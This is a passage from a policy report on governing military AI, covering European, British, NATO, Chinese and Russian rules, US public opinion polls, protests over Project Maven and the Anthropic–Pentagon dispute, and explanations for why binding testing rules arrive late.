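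Support fell by about 40% between the second and third summits. This is some evidence against the case for voluntary norms, because if states object to treaties mainly because treaties are binding, a non-binding list of fairly ordinary principles should attract more of them. But some governments may have declined to endorse the third document because it was more detailed, or because relations between Washington and its allies were tense that winter, rather than because they opposed testing. The United States declined less than a month after Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to remove barriers to AI, including testing requirements.

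### Why European law leaves defence out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hospitals or by the police, to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. It excludes any AI system sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The AI Act gives two legal reasons for excluding military AI. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and it places defence policy under separate rules, under which governments normally decide unanimously and cannot pass ordinary EU legislation. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, which was a poor legal basis for rules on how armies test weapons.

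The Act's preamble adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. This was a reasonable view in 2024, when the talks in Geneva were due to finish their draft within two years. But by December 2026, the international rules to which European law deferred still did not exist.

The exclusion applies only to systems that are "exclusively" military, so if a company sells the same recogniser to an army and a border police force, the police version must meet the Act's requirements. The army may benefit from the documentation and testing, but a version built only for the army does not have to meet the requirements.

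The EU AI Act's exclusion of military systems may matter less than it seems. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act's robustness requirement contains no metrics, tests or thresholds. It leaves those to technical standards, and the one international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted was highly generic. Suppliers must therefore make their systems robust without knowing what they have to demonstrate.

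Tamponi and colleagues propose asking what must stay stable and against which changes. A shop may tolerate false alarms from a system that catches most thieves, while a video filter for children should block some harmless films rather than let a harmful one through. For a weapon that attacks vehicles, the requirement might be that its false alarm rate rises by no more than a stated amount in snow, in smoke or when an enemy uses decoys. The researchers want general standards for shared terms and separate ones for each field. Defence ministries could adopt their method without a change to EU law.

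In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty requires parties to take measures to promote reliable systems, but it does not cover national defence. The Council's 1949 statute excludes defence from all its work because Western European governments were dealing with it through military alliances. The drafters therefore had little choice about leaving it out, whereas parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are free to regulate weapons but disagree about whether they should.

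### British and NATO rules

European armed forces have rules for AI, but most are internal. Britain's are among the most detailed that are public. Its Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles in June 2022, and in November 2024 it published a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which tells staff how to apply them. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

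The British principle on reliability requires a system to perform as expected within acceptable limits. The ministry must keep reviewing and testing those limits, particularly when a system learns over time or when troops deploy it "in new contexts". Under this wording, moving a recognition system from desert to forest would itself be a reason to test it again. The Pentagon's equivalent requires testing only within a system's defined uses.

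The directive also covers decision-support software, which the UN talks leave out. It has the same weakness as the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, because the ministry that wrote the rules also applies them and can change them. It sets no general error limit, and outsiders cannot easily find out how often a project has failed an assessment. Britain also promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in autonomous weapons, a phrase about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

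NATO's rules are looser still. The alliance adopted six principles in October 2021, on lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and bias. Its reliability principle closely follows the Pentagon's, including the limit to "well-defined" uses. The principles are political commitments that each ally carries out through its own procedures. This makes sense for an alliance whose members own most of its weapons, but it means that each of the 32 members can interpret "well-defined" differently.

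NATO's purchase of Maven in 2025 was a practical test of the principles. The alliance announced that it had bought the system only six months after stating its requirement, one of the fastest purchases in its history. In the announcement, NATO gave no accuracy figures and did not explain how it had applied its reliability principle. The alliance may have tested the software thoroughly in private, but the public cannot judge whether it did.

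### What is known about China and Russia

China has published positions on military AI but no detailed internal policy comparable to the Pentagon's directive. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that are lethal, involve no human at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently must have all five features to be banned. Very few armed forces would want such a weapon, and adding an off switch would be enough to exempt it.

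China's standard for "acceptable" weapons sounds stricter. The weapons should be secure, reliable and controllable, and people should be able to suspend them at any time. The paper does not explain how to test this.

China has general regulations on testing military equipment, which took effect in February 2022. State media described a sequence of performance trials, operational trials and assessment in service. As described, this resembles the American system, and the last stage could reveal problems that appear only in use. Neither the full text nor the test results are public, and China has no counterpart to GAO that publishes audits.

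Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles for a 2024 study and found Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, weak testing and AI that they could not trust in combat. This is some evidence against a common assumption among supporters of faster American adoption that China is racing ahead without regard for reliability. But articles by academics and officers do not show what commanders decide, and China could well field systems that its own experts distrust, as the United States has.

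Even less is public about Russia. It has told other governments that in 2022 its defence ministry approved a "concept" for developing and using weapons with AI. Russia accepts that people should keep control of such weapons, but insists that each state decide what form that control takes. It has published no test results or error rates.

The battlefield evidence is more specific, though it comes from Russia's enemy. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined a Russian drone called the V2U and reported that it used AI to find and select targets on its own. If so, Russia was already using the kind of weapon it had refused to negotiate new rules for. Investigators can identify the chips and cameras in a captured drone, but they cannot learn from it how Russia tested the weapon or what error rate Russian commanders would accept.

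## Public opinion and protest, 2018–2026

Voters, employees and customers can put pressure on armed forces and their suppliers even when governments can't agree on a treaty. In polls from 2025 and 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted a person to decide before a weapon kills anyone, but people were more open to AI that only advises. Protests have briefly changed what some companies would sell but have had little visible effect on what the Pentagon buys.

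### Polls on autonomous weapons

Fox News polled 1,001 registered US voters on 20–23 March 2026, three weeks into the war with Iran. Asked about military strikes that could kill people, 93% wanted a human to make the final decision and 7% would leave it to AI alone. Nearly two-thirds were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons, while about four in ten were comfortable with it. Since only 7% would give AI the final say, many of those who were comfortable probably imagined weapons that still need a person's approval to strike.

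The polling firm Morning Consult asked Americans similar questions for two organisations with an interest in the answers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, published its results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The results for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, are in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Vigers and Lall describe an earlier Gallup poll in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, and Axios gives the poll's sample and dates in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

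| Poll | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 1,001 voters, March 2026 | Who should make the final decision on a strike that could kill? | Human 93%, AI alone 7% |
| ITIF, 1,976 adults, February 2026 | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | Yes 79% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2,200 adults, March 2026 | Should policy require an operator's approval before an AI-powered system can kill a target? | Yes 73%, no 12%, not sure 15% |
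| The same poll | Should AI weapons ever be allowed to decide on their own when to take a life? | Agree 29%, disagree 57%, not sure 14% |
| Vigers and Lall, 3,128 adults, April–May 2025 | Should the US develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | Support 39%, oppose 48% |

Much of the variation comes from the wording. Fox's figures include no undecided respondents, and excluding them from the advocacy group's poll raises support for requiring an operator's approval from 73% to 85%. The same respondents were much less united when asked whether AI weapons should "ever" decide alone, perhaps because some could think of an exception, such as shooting down missiles.

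Three-quarters of respondents to ITIF's survey said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, with almost no difference between Democrats (77%) and Republicans (73%). Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Another 49% supported research but not deployment, and 13% opposed even research.

### Polls on AI that advises

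The most detailed survey that separates advice from autonomy covers nine countries. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, had the polling firm Ipsos question 1,000 people in each country between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The average ratings in three of the countries were:

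| Use of AI | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 |
| Identify potential targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 |
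| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 |

In all nine countries, people rated the autonomous weapon lowest. But its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where the margin of error (about 3.75 to 4.03) includes 4. The question described the weapon as a "defence system", which probably made it sound more acceptable than one sent out to hunt for targets.

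These ratings are hard to reconcile with Americans' average agreement of 6.05 out of 7 with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Some of them must have endorsed that principle and then rated an autonomous weapon that violates it as fairly appropriate. Americans also found the principle easier to judge than the weapon. About 7% gave no rating for the principle, compared with 22% for the weapon.

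Software such as Maven falls under the fourth and fifth rows, and the public seems mildly in favour of it when a survey describes it this way. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults on 19–23 March, found less support with different wording, with 36% supporting the military "using AI to select military targets" and 51% opposing it. "Select" could mean proposing a target or choosing it, so it isn't clear which kind of system people opposed. The timing may also have affected the results, since Ipsos had finished nearly all its interviews before the war with Iran, and Quinnipiac began after the strike on the Minab school had been in the news for weeks.

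Opinion differed widely by party and age. Republicans supported AI target selection by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. Among adults born after 1996, 69% opposed it. The country as a whole was almost evenly split on AI for military surveillance, 45% to 44%.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society in general. Each extra point on the scale for that belief was associated with 0.45 points more support. Willingness to use military force came next, at 0.17. Moral objection to lethal autonomy had almost no connection with views of the six uses taken together, though it did predict opposition to the autonomous weapon. A survey taken at one time can't establish causation, but these results suggest that people judge targeting software largely by what they think of AI in ordinary life.

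### What changes people's minds

In Gallup's poll, 53% of respondents would support American development of autonomous weapons if other countries developed them first, and 32% would oppose it. Support was 14 points lower without that condition. Gallup did not describe this as a randomised experiment, so some respondents may simply have reacted to the contrast between the two questions. The scenario is plausible to many Americans. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 36% think China is ahead in developing AI and 12% think the United States is.

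Experiments give stronger evidence because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. Michael Horowitz reported two experiments in his 2016 paper *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*. Americans became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons after reading that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if that would protect US troops.

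In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested whether opposition to autonomous weapons depends on accidents, on who is responsible for them, or on the indignity of being killed by a machine. Americans' views clearly depended on whether they thought the weapon was more or less prone to error than one operated by people. The researchers found limited evidence that concern for human dignity drives opposition.

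Much of the opposition is about reliability, and evidence of failure could strengthen it. The experiment also shows how easily a manufacturer's claim of high accuracy could weaken it. A respondent who reads that a weapon errs less often than a soldier does not learn where its errors were measured, and a brittle weapon may err more often elsewhere.

### What practitioners think

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked people who work in the field about many of the same issues. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 Americans, collected between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

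Of the practitioners, 96% would reserve any decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, and 56% would prohibit lethal autonomy without human authorisation. The 56% is well below the 79% of the public who wanted a human to make the final decision, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the practitioners were choosing red lines from a list and may have left one out without opposing it. Arms control for AI-enabled weapons was favoured by 61% of practitioners and opposed by 10%.

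The practitioners' main worry about military AI was speed, with 62% ranking AI that accelerates decisions beyond human command among their top three risks. In their written answers, many called current systems unreliable, and some complained that the government has no independent way to check a supplier's claims. Jack Shanahan, who ran Maven in its early years, warns in the foreword he co-wrote that "the algorithms fail exactly where the data is dirtiest." About three-quarters of the practitioners rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risks, a higher share than for any other safeguard.

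But many of the same people blamed slow purchasing and excessive caution for holding the military back. When asked to choose between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Few would agree with either Hegseth's January strategy or a call to halt military AI.

The sample is a weak basis for percentages because the researchers invited 350 people through their own professional networks, and those who already worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. The written answers are more useful because they show that people with long government experience see the lack of independent testing as a problem.

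### Google's employees and Maven

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was supplying image recognition software to Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that they believed Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

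The Google employees who protested Project Maven objected to military work as such, not to mistakes made by the software, so greater accuracy would not have satisfied them and might have worried them more.

Google gave the employees protesting Project Maven, its Pentagon AI contract, much of what they wanted. In June 2018 it announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with those principles. But it never promised to stop working with the military, and in 2022 it won a share of the successor to the cloud contract. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons. That December its Gemini model was the first on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform.

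The protest did not stop Maven, because other companies, chiefly Palantir, took over the work. It may have helped persuade the Pentagon to write its ethical principles, since officials wanted engineers to be willing to work with them, but the main evidence for this is the timing. The protest may also have unintentionally moved the project to companies whose staff mostly did not object to it.

### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

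Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in April 2013. It has since grown to more than 250 groups, which want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and keeps the rest under meaningful human control.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons argue on moral grounds that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, and that nobody can properly be held to account for what it does. They also warn that such weapons are unpredictable. Perfect reliability would address only the last objection. Members of the public who oppose the weapons seem to have similar priorities. In an Ipsos poll conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 28 countries at the end of 2020, 61% of respondents opposed using these weapons, and the reason opponents gave most often was that machines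 should not be allowed to kill.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots helped put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda and keep them there, though the talks have produced no treaty. It has had less apparent effect on procurement. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, weeks after the campaign formed, but officials had been drafting it for much longer. The phrase "killer robots" also does not draw attention to decision-support software such as Maven and Lavender.

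### Reaction to the Anthropic dispute

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, the company had more public support than its opponent, but many people had no opinion. YouGov (2026) found that 44% of Americans thought AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while 25% thought the military should be able to use them as it wants. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do with a company that refuses to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons:

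| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Negotiate limits or safeguards | 41% |
| Require the company to allow those uses | 12% |
| Ban the company from doing business in the US | 16% |
| Not sure | 31% |

The dispute also divided Democrats and Republicans, though apparently more over who should set limits on military AI than over whether there should be any. In ITIF's poll, 81% of each party wanted a human to make the final decision to use lethal force. In YouGov's poll, Democrats backed the companies' right to set limits by 64% to 10%, while Republicans sided with the military by 47% to 24%.

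Hundreds of employees at Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI backed the company in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their employers to refuse the same two uses. On the night Trump banned Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Customers reacted within a day. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

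Unlike in 2018, most of the signatories were not asking their companies to leave military work. Anthropic itself wanted to continue it. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google did raise reliability. They filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit arguing, among other things, that current models could not be trusted to choose human targets on their own. Customers' reasons are harder to know, because a customer may delete an app out of anger about surveillance, autonomous weapons or Trump.

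OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. The protest therefore changed the contract's terms on privacy, but not on how well a model must work. The Pentagon went on replacing Claude, and the courts split over whether it could blacklist Anthropic. Members of Congress then introduced several bills on the same limits. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list a bipartisan House bill on human authority over autonomous weapons and Senate proposals from Slotkin and Gillibrand. None had become law by early December.

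### Concern without much information

Military AI is not a leading issue for most voters. Even at the height of the Anthropic dispute, 56% told ITIF's pollsters that they had heard little or nothing about it, and 12% had heard a lot. In the Fox News poll, 66% were extremely or very concerned about AI in general, compared with 86% for inflation and 81% for healthcare. A Quinnipiac University poll found that more people opposed an AI data centre in their community (65%) than opposed AI target selection (51%). A data centre can raise household electricity bills, while few Americans will ever encounter a targeting program.

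Concern about AI in general remained high through the autumn. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac University's September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Neither question mentioned the armed forces, though a politician could cite either figure in favour of stricter military testing.

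The public also has little information for judging whether a military system is dependable or brittle. People know about the Air Force's failed target recogniser because a general chose to describe it, and about the marines in the cardboard box because an official told the story to an author. Maven's accuracy figures came from journalists. The Pentagon has kept the Minab investigation secret and taken 25 years of weapons-testing reports off its public website.

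People's confidence in their understanding of AI is a poor guide to how much they know about it. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 59% said they understood the basics of AI, but on average they judged only 48% of 12 factual statements correctly. Daily users were far more confident but scored 49%.

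Most people who say that AI is too unreliable for war are probably drawing on their experience of chatbots. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% trusted information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. If people judge military AI by everyday AI, as Jungherr and colleagues suggest, better chatbots could make the public more comfortable with targeting software even if that software still fails in snow.

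## Why responses come late

Armed forces and legislatures rarely respond as soon as someone demonstrates a fault. The table lists the delay for nine faults. A response counts as binding if people already have to obey it when they test, buy or use a system, so principles and unfinished standards do not count. Each delay starts when the fault showed up in a test or in use, except in the last row, where it starts with the cut. If there has been no response, the delay runs to early December 2026.

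| Fault | When people knew | Shown in a test or in use | Binding response | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons pass unrealistic tests and fail in combat | By 1967, when a House subcommittee investigated the M16 | By 1967, in Vietnam | September 1983: law creating the testing office | About 16 years |
| Patriot's software mistakes aircraft for missiles | Before 2003, from operational tests | March–April 2003: three allied airmen killed | November 2012: Directive 3000.09, which exempts base defences like Patriot from senior review | Over 9 years, partial |
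| People accept wrong advice from software | 1999, from experiments | 2003, in Patriot crews | **None** for software that only advises | 23 years so far |
| Opponents can fool image recognisers | December 2013 | 2016, with printed pictures | November 2012 for autonomous weapons; **none** for other software | Rule came first for weapons; 10 years so far for the rest |
| Targeting software loses accuracy in new places | January 2017, when JASON questioned the reliability of neural networks | December 2017, in Maven's first week | **None**; a 2025 law orders a test method by June 2027 | 9 years so far |
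| A recogniser is far more confident than accurate | 2019, from research | By December 2021, in an Air Force experiment | **None** | 5 years so far |
| Language models give erratic advice in a crisis | 2024 | 2024, in war games | **None** | 2 years so far |
| Target records go out of date | 2019, when an analyst noticed the Minab school | February 2026: the Minab strike | 2026: Central Command's own rules, but no law | Months, in one command |
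| The testing office loses most of its civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2026, in GAO's review | December 2025: section 904 | Under 7 months after the cut |

Four of the nine faults have no binding response, and three more have only a partial one.

The table probably makes delays look longer than they usually are, because it lists well-known faults. When soldiers found a badly designed pin in the Javelin missile, the Army redesigned the pin, and few outsiders needed to hear about the problem. Some dates are also debatable. If the 2025 law counts as a response from the day it passed, the delay for targeting software is eight years instead of nine.

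### Secrecy about failures

The longest delays don't fit secrecy as the main cause, because rules were slow to follow even after the faults became public. Congress knew about the M16 in 1967, Britain published its findings on the Patriot shootdown in 2004, and the researchers who first fooled image recognisers published their results. The cut to the testing office, which the press reported within days, does fit an explanation based on secrecy.

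Secrecy better explains why nobody outside the Pentagon knows how common the faults are. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the military's AI inventories are secret. Unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. A 2024 memorandum from President Biden required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI but did not require them to give the list to Congress.

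They also report that in 2019, seven years after Directive 3000.09 took effect, the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever needed the directive's senior review. In 2023 it would not say whether this was still true. Perhaps no service had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the exemptions covered every weapon proposed. Either way, the directive was a weaker response to the Patriot deaths than its date in the table suggests.

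### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

The first half of the dilemma fits military AI poorly. JASON warned about neural networks three months before the memo that created Maven, when the Pentagon could have changed its plans with almost no difficulty.

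The second half fits better. Maven began as a pilot project, and the Pentagon now plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, according to Toh and Ayoub, almost three times what it first budgeted in 2024. In 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts with Palantir into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Still, once the Pentagon's leaders wanted to drop Claude, they moved 90% of their classified AI work elsewhere in little more than six months. Replacing one language model with another is easier than doing without one, but the move suggests that unwillingness is a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty.

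*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines the related "pacing problem" as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The example of rifles suggests that pace is not the main difficulty, because rifles change slowly and Congress still took 16 years to act.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, considers knowledge and control separately and finds that societies have often managed both. Some new technologies did harm in a familiar way, for instance by emitting a known pollutant. The risks of others, such as nuclear power and airliners, were hard to calculate, but engineers could build in several layers of protection. Those systems also had competent operators, a limited number of sites or standard designs, and wide agreement that safety was worth paying for.

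By this account, the Pentagon's main difficulty with targeting software is controlling it. Engineers already understood distribution shift when Maven started. But the software runs in many commands, developers change it often, and officials disagree about whether caution is worth the delay.

The article also describes a bias that may matter more than timing. Political pressure tends to favour catching more fish when nobody knows how many a fishery can safely yield. Similarly, a commander who needs to use a recogniser in snow, but has no error rate for snow, has a reason to assume the rate is low.

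Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list include keeping several options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. The Pentagon has made some progress on keeping its options open. On 1 May 2026 it raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They add that it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match, so it can change suppliers more easily but may not know which is most reliable.

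### Blame on the operator

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The public and the press hold the nearest person responsible, even if that person had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, though some mentioned further down that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on this aircraft model.

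Certification rules help shift blame from the system to its human operator. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a handover that goes wrong counts as the pilot's failure. Human approval of targets could have a similar effect, because if a person approves every target that software proposes, each wrong strike is formally that person's mistake.

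On this theory, armed forces would respond to accidents with reminders and retraining and leave the machine unchanged. The Patriot shootdowns don't fit, because the British and American reviews both identified faults in the equipment, and the general rules still took nine years to appear. The Minab strike fits better. Officials first blamed human error, and reports that Maven had played a larger role came six months later. Elish expects operators to be blamed immediately after a well-publicised accident. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The press did not learn of this until nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time the manufacturer had already taken the blame.

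But Central Command did change Maven after Minab, and people really had failed to correct the target database. The theory also can't explain delays after a failed test, when there is no accident and nobody to blame. Elish chose a few civilian cases to illustrate the idea and did not measure how often the pattern occurs.

Unclear rules make this kind of blame more likely. Toh and Ayoub point out that Directive 3000.09 does not specify who is responsible when a weapon causes unlawful damage. The responsible party could be the operator, the commander or the company that built the weapon.

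### Voluntary guidance

Publishing AI principles may delay binding rules by letting officials show that they have already acted. The Pentagon issued principles in 2020, tenets in 2021 and a plan in 2022, but it still has no binding accuracy standard for targeting software.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with Silicon Valley, tried to make the principles practical. In 2021 it gave suppliers worksheets with questions such as how they evaluated performance and prevented manipulation of their models. Its own review a year later found that suppliers often left out sensitive information or even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The department lacked the staff and tools to check the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor", as quoted by Toh and Ayoub. The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025.

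This is good evidence that the guidance was weak, but not that it delayed anything stronger. Guidance sometimes leads to binding rules. The Pentagon put its 2020 principles into the 2023 directive, and a Senate committee wants to put a phrase from the directive into law. Also, during the delays over the M16 and Patriot, officials had no AI principles to use as an excuse.

### Suppliers' influence

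Companies that sell AI to the military now play a larger part in making policy. More than 100 recommendations from the commission that Eric Schmidt chaired became law in 2021. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in 2025. That year the Army also commissioned four technology executives, including Palantir's Shyam Sankar and one from OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve to advise on AI. Obadal promised to stay out of most matters affecting Anduril, and the Army says the four executives will have no part in its contracts with companies.

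Toh and Ayoub also report that Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about twice what it spent in 2020, and that Anduril spent $1.7 million, about three times its 2020 spending. Palantir's spending was about 0.5% of its $903 million in defence revenue. Lockheed Martin, the largest defence contractor, spent $11.7 million, or about 0.015% of its $76 billion in defence revenue. Palantir therefore spent roughly 30 times as much per dollar of defence revenue, although both companies have other customers and lobby on other subjects.

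Lobbying by these companies can't explain the two longest completed delays. Palantir did not exist during the first and was still a small contractor when the second ended in 2012. Suppliers also want different things. Anthropic asked for limits on its own product, and Schmidt's commission called for much tougher testing. After its drones crashed in trials and another company's boats had trouble running its software, Anduril acknowledged the value of tests that catch problems before a system reaches the field.

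Contract terms give suppliers a more direct advantage. The Pentagon buys prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. Spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. These agreements make it easier for suppliers to keep the rights to technology that the government paid them to develop. If those rights cover the training data, government testers may be unable to find out which landscapes are missing from it.

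However, Congress and the Pentagon created those terms, and sometimes the buyer itself neglects testing. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Army had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept a Microsoft augmented-reality headset. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and most of the soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment.

### Low public attention

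Public attention does not seem to determine how quickly the rules change. The fastest law in the table followed an office reorganisation that few voters noticed. The Minab strike was news around the world, but so far it has changed procedures in only one command. One reason may be that most Americans, according to polls, want a person to approve lethal strikes but worry more about prices.

The attention of a few well-placed people seems to matter more than wide publicity. In 2025 the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee objected to the cut, and Congress was already working on a defence bill that could include a response. Publicity may still help over a longer period, as it probably did before 1983.

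### The arms race as a game

Another explanation for late rules is that either side in an arms race would fall behind if it stopped to test while its rival was fielding weapons. Sankar blames regulation and bureaucracy for weakening the West's ability to deter China. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this reasoning lowers safety standards so far that the resulting weapons may put the United States at a disadvantage.

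A simple game helps to show what they disagree about. Two rivals each decide whether to test a system fully or field it early. The payoffs are illustrative, and *f* is the cost of the failures that a side suffers by fielding early. These are the payoffs for one side, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | Rival tests | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 3 | 1 |
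| Field early | 4 − *f* | 2 − *f* |

Fielding early is better than testing if 4 − *f* > 3 when the rival tests, and if 2 − *f* > 1 when the rival fields early. Both conditions reduce to *f* < 1, so each side should field early if *f* is below 1 and test if *f* is above 1, whatever the other does.

If *f* is 0.5, both sides field early and get 1.5 each, half of what they would get if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to test would help both sides, but each could gain by breaking it, and neither could easily check how well the other had tested its software.

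If *f* is 1.5, no agreement is needed. Testing gives 3 instead of 2.5 against a rival that tests, and 1 instead of 0.5 against one that doesn't.

The dispute therefore turns partly on how costly brittleness is. One way to estimate *f* is:

*f* = chance of a serious failure × cost of that failure

If a serious failure counts as a loss of 10 on this scale, fielding a system early is the better choice only if the chance of such a failure is below 10%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the chance is that low takes about 30 realistic trials without a serious failure. A government that skips the trials is guessing which version of the game it is in. If its leaders believe *f* is 0.5 when it is 1.5, they will field the system early and do worse than if they had tested it.

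The result also depends on how much a side gains by being early, which is set at 1 in these payoffs. Kane and Chaudhry think military competition depends on how broadly a force adopts a technology, not on who fields the most advanced system first. If they are right, the gain is smaller and testing is worthwhile at a lower *f*. They point out that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so hurrying does not always make a force early.

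But being caught without the system could be disastrous. Suppose a side that tests gets −1 instead of 1 when its rival fields early. A side then does better by fielding early if its rival fields early and *f* is below 3, or if its rival tests and *f* is below 1. For any *f* between 1 and 3, each side does best by copying the other, so they could end up both testing or both rushing. In this version, trustworthy information about the rival's testing is very valuable, because each side would prefer to test if it expected the other to test.

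The two sides may also lose different amounts from failure (*f*). If *f* is 0.5 for one government and 1.5 for the other, the first should field early and the second should test. The second ends up well behind, with 1 against 3.5, but it would have had only 0.5 if it had also fielded early. A rival's decision not to test is therefore not always a good reason to stop testing.

Rivalry alone does not prevent binding rules. Congress created the testing office in 1983, during one of the tensest years of the Cold War.

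### Early rules and deliberate risks

Some responses came early. A year before researchers showed how easily an opponent could fool a neural network, Directive 3000.09 required testers to try autonomous weapons against an enemy who adapts. Governments also banned blinding lasers before armed forces used them widely.

Early rules like these can work without anyone predicting exactly how a technology will fail. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) discusses a book in which the governance scholar Matthijs Maas doubts that governments can usefully ban AI techniques, since many have both harmful and harmless uses. Red lines have historically worked better, though people still have to define the harm they want to prevent. A red line restricting AI in the command of nuclear weapons seems to be gaining support.

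Congress also responded to the testing cuts in less than seven months, before GAO had finished its review. This shows that Congress can act quickly, although section 904 left the Pentagon to judge how much money the office needed.

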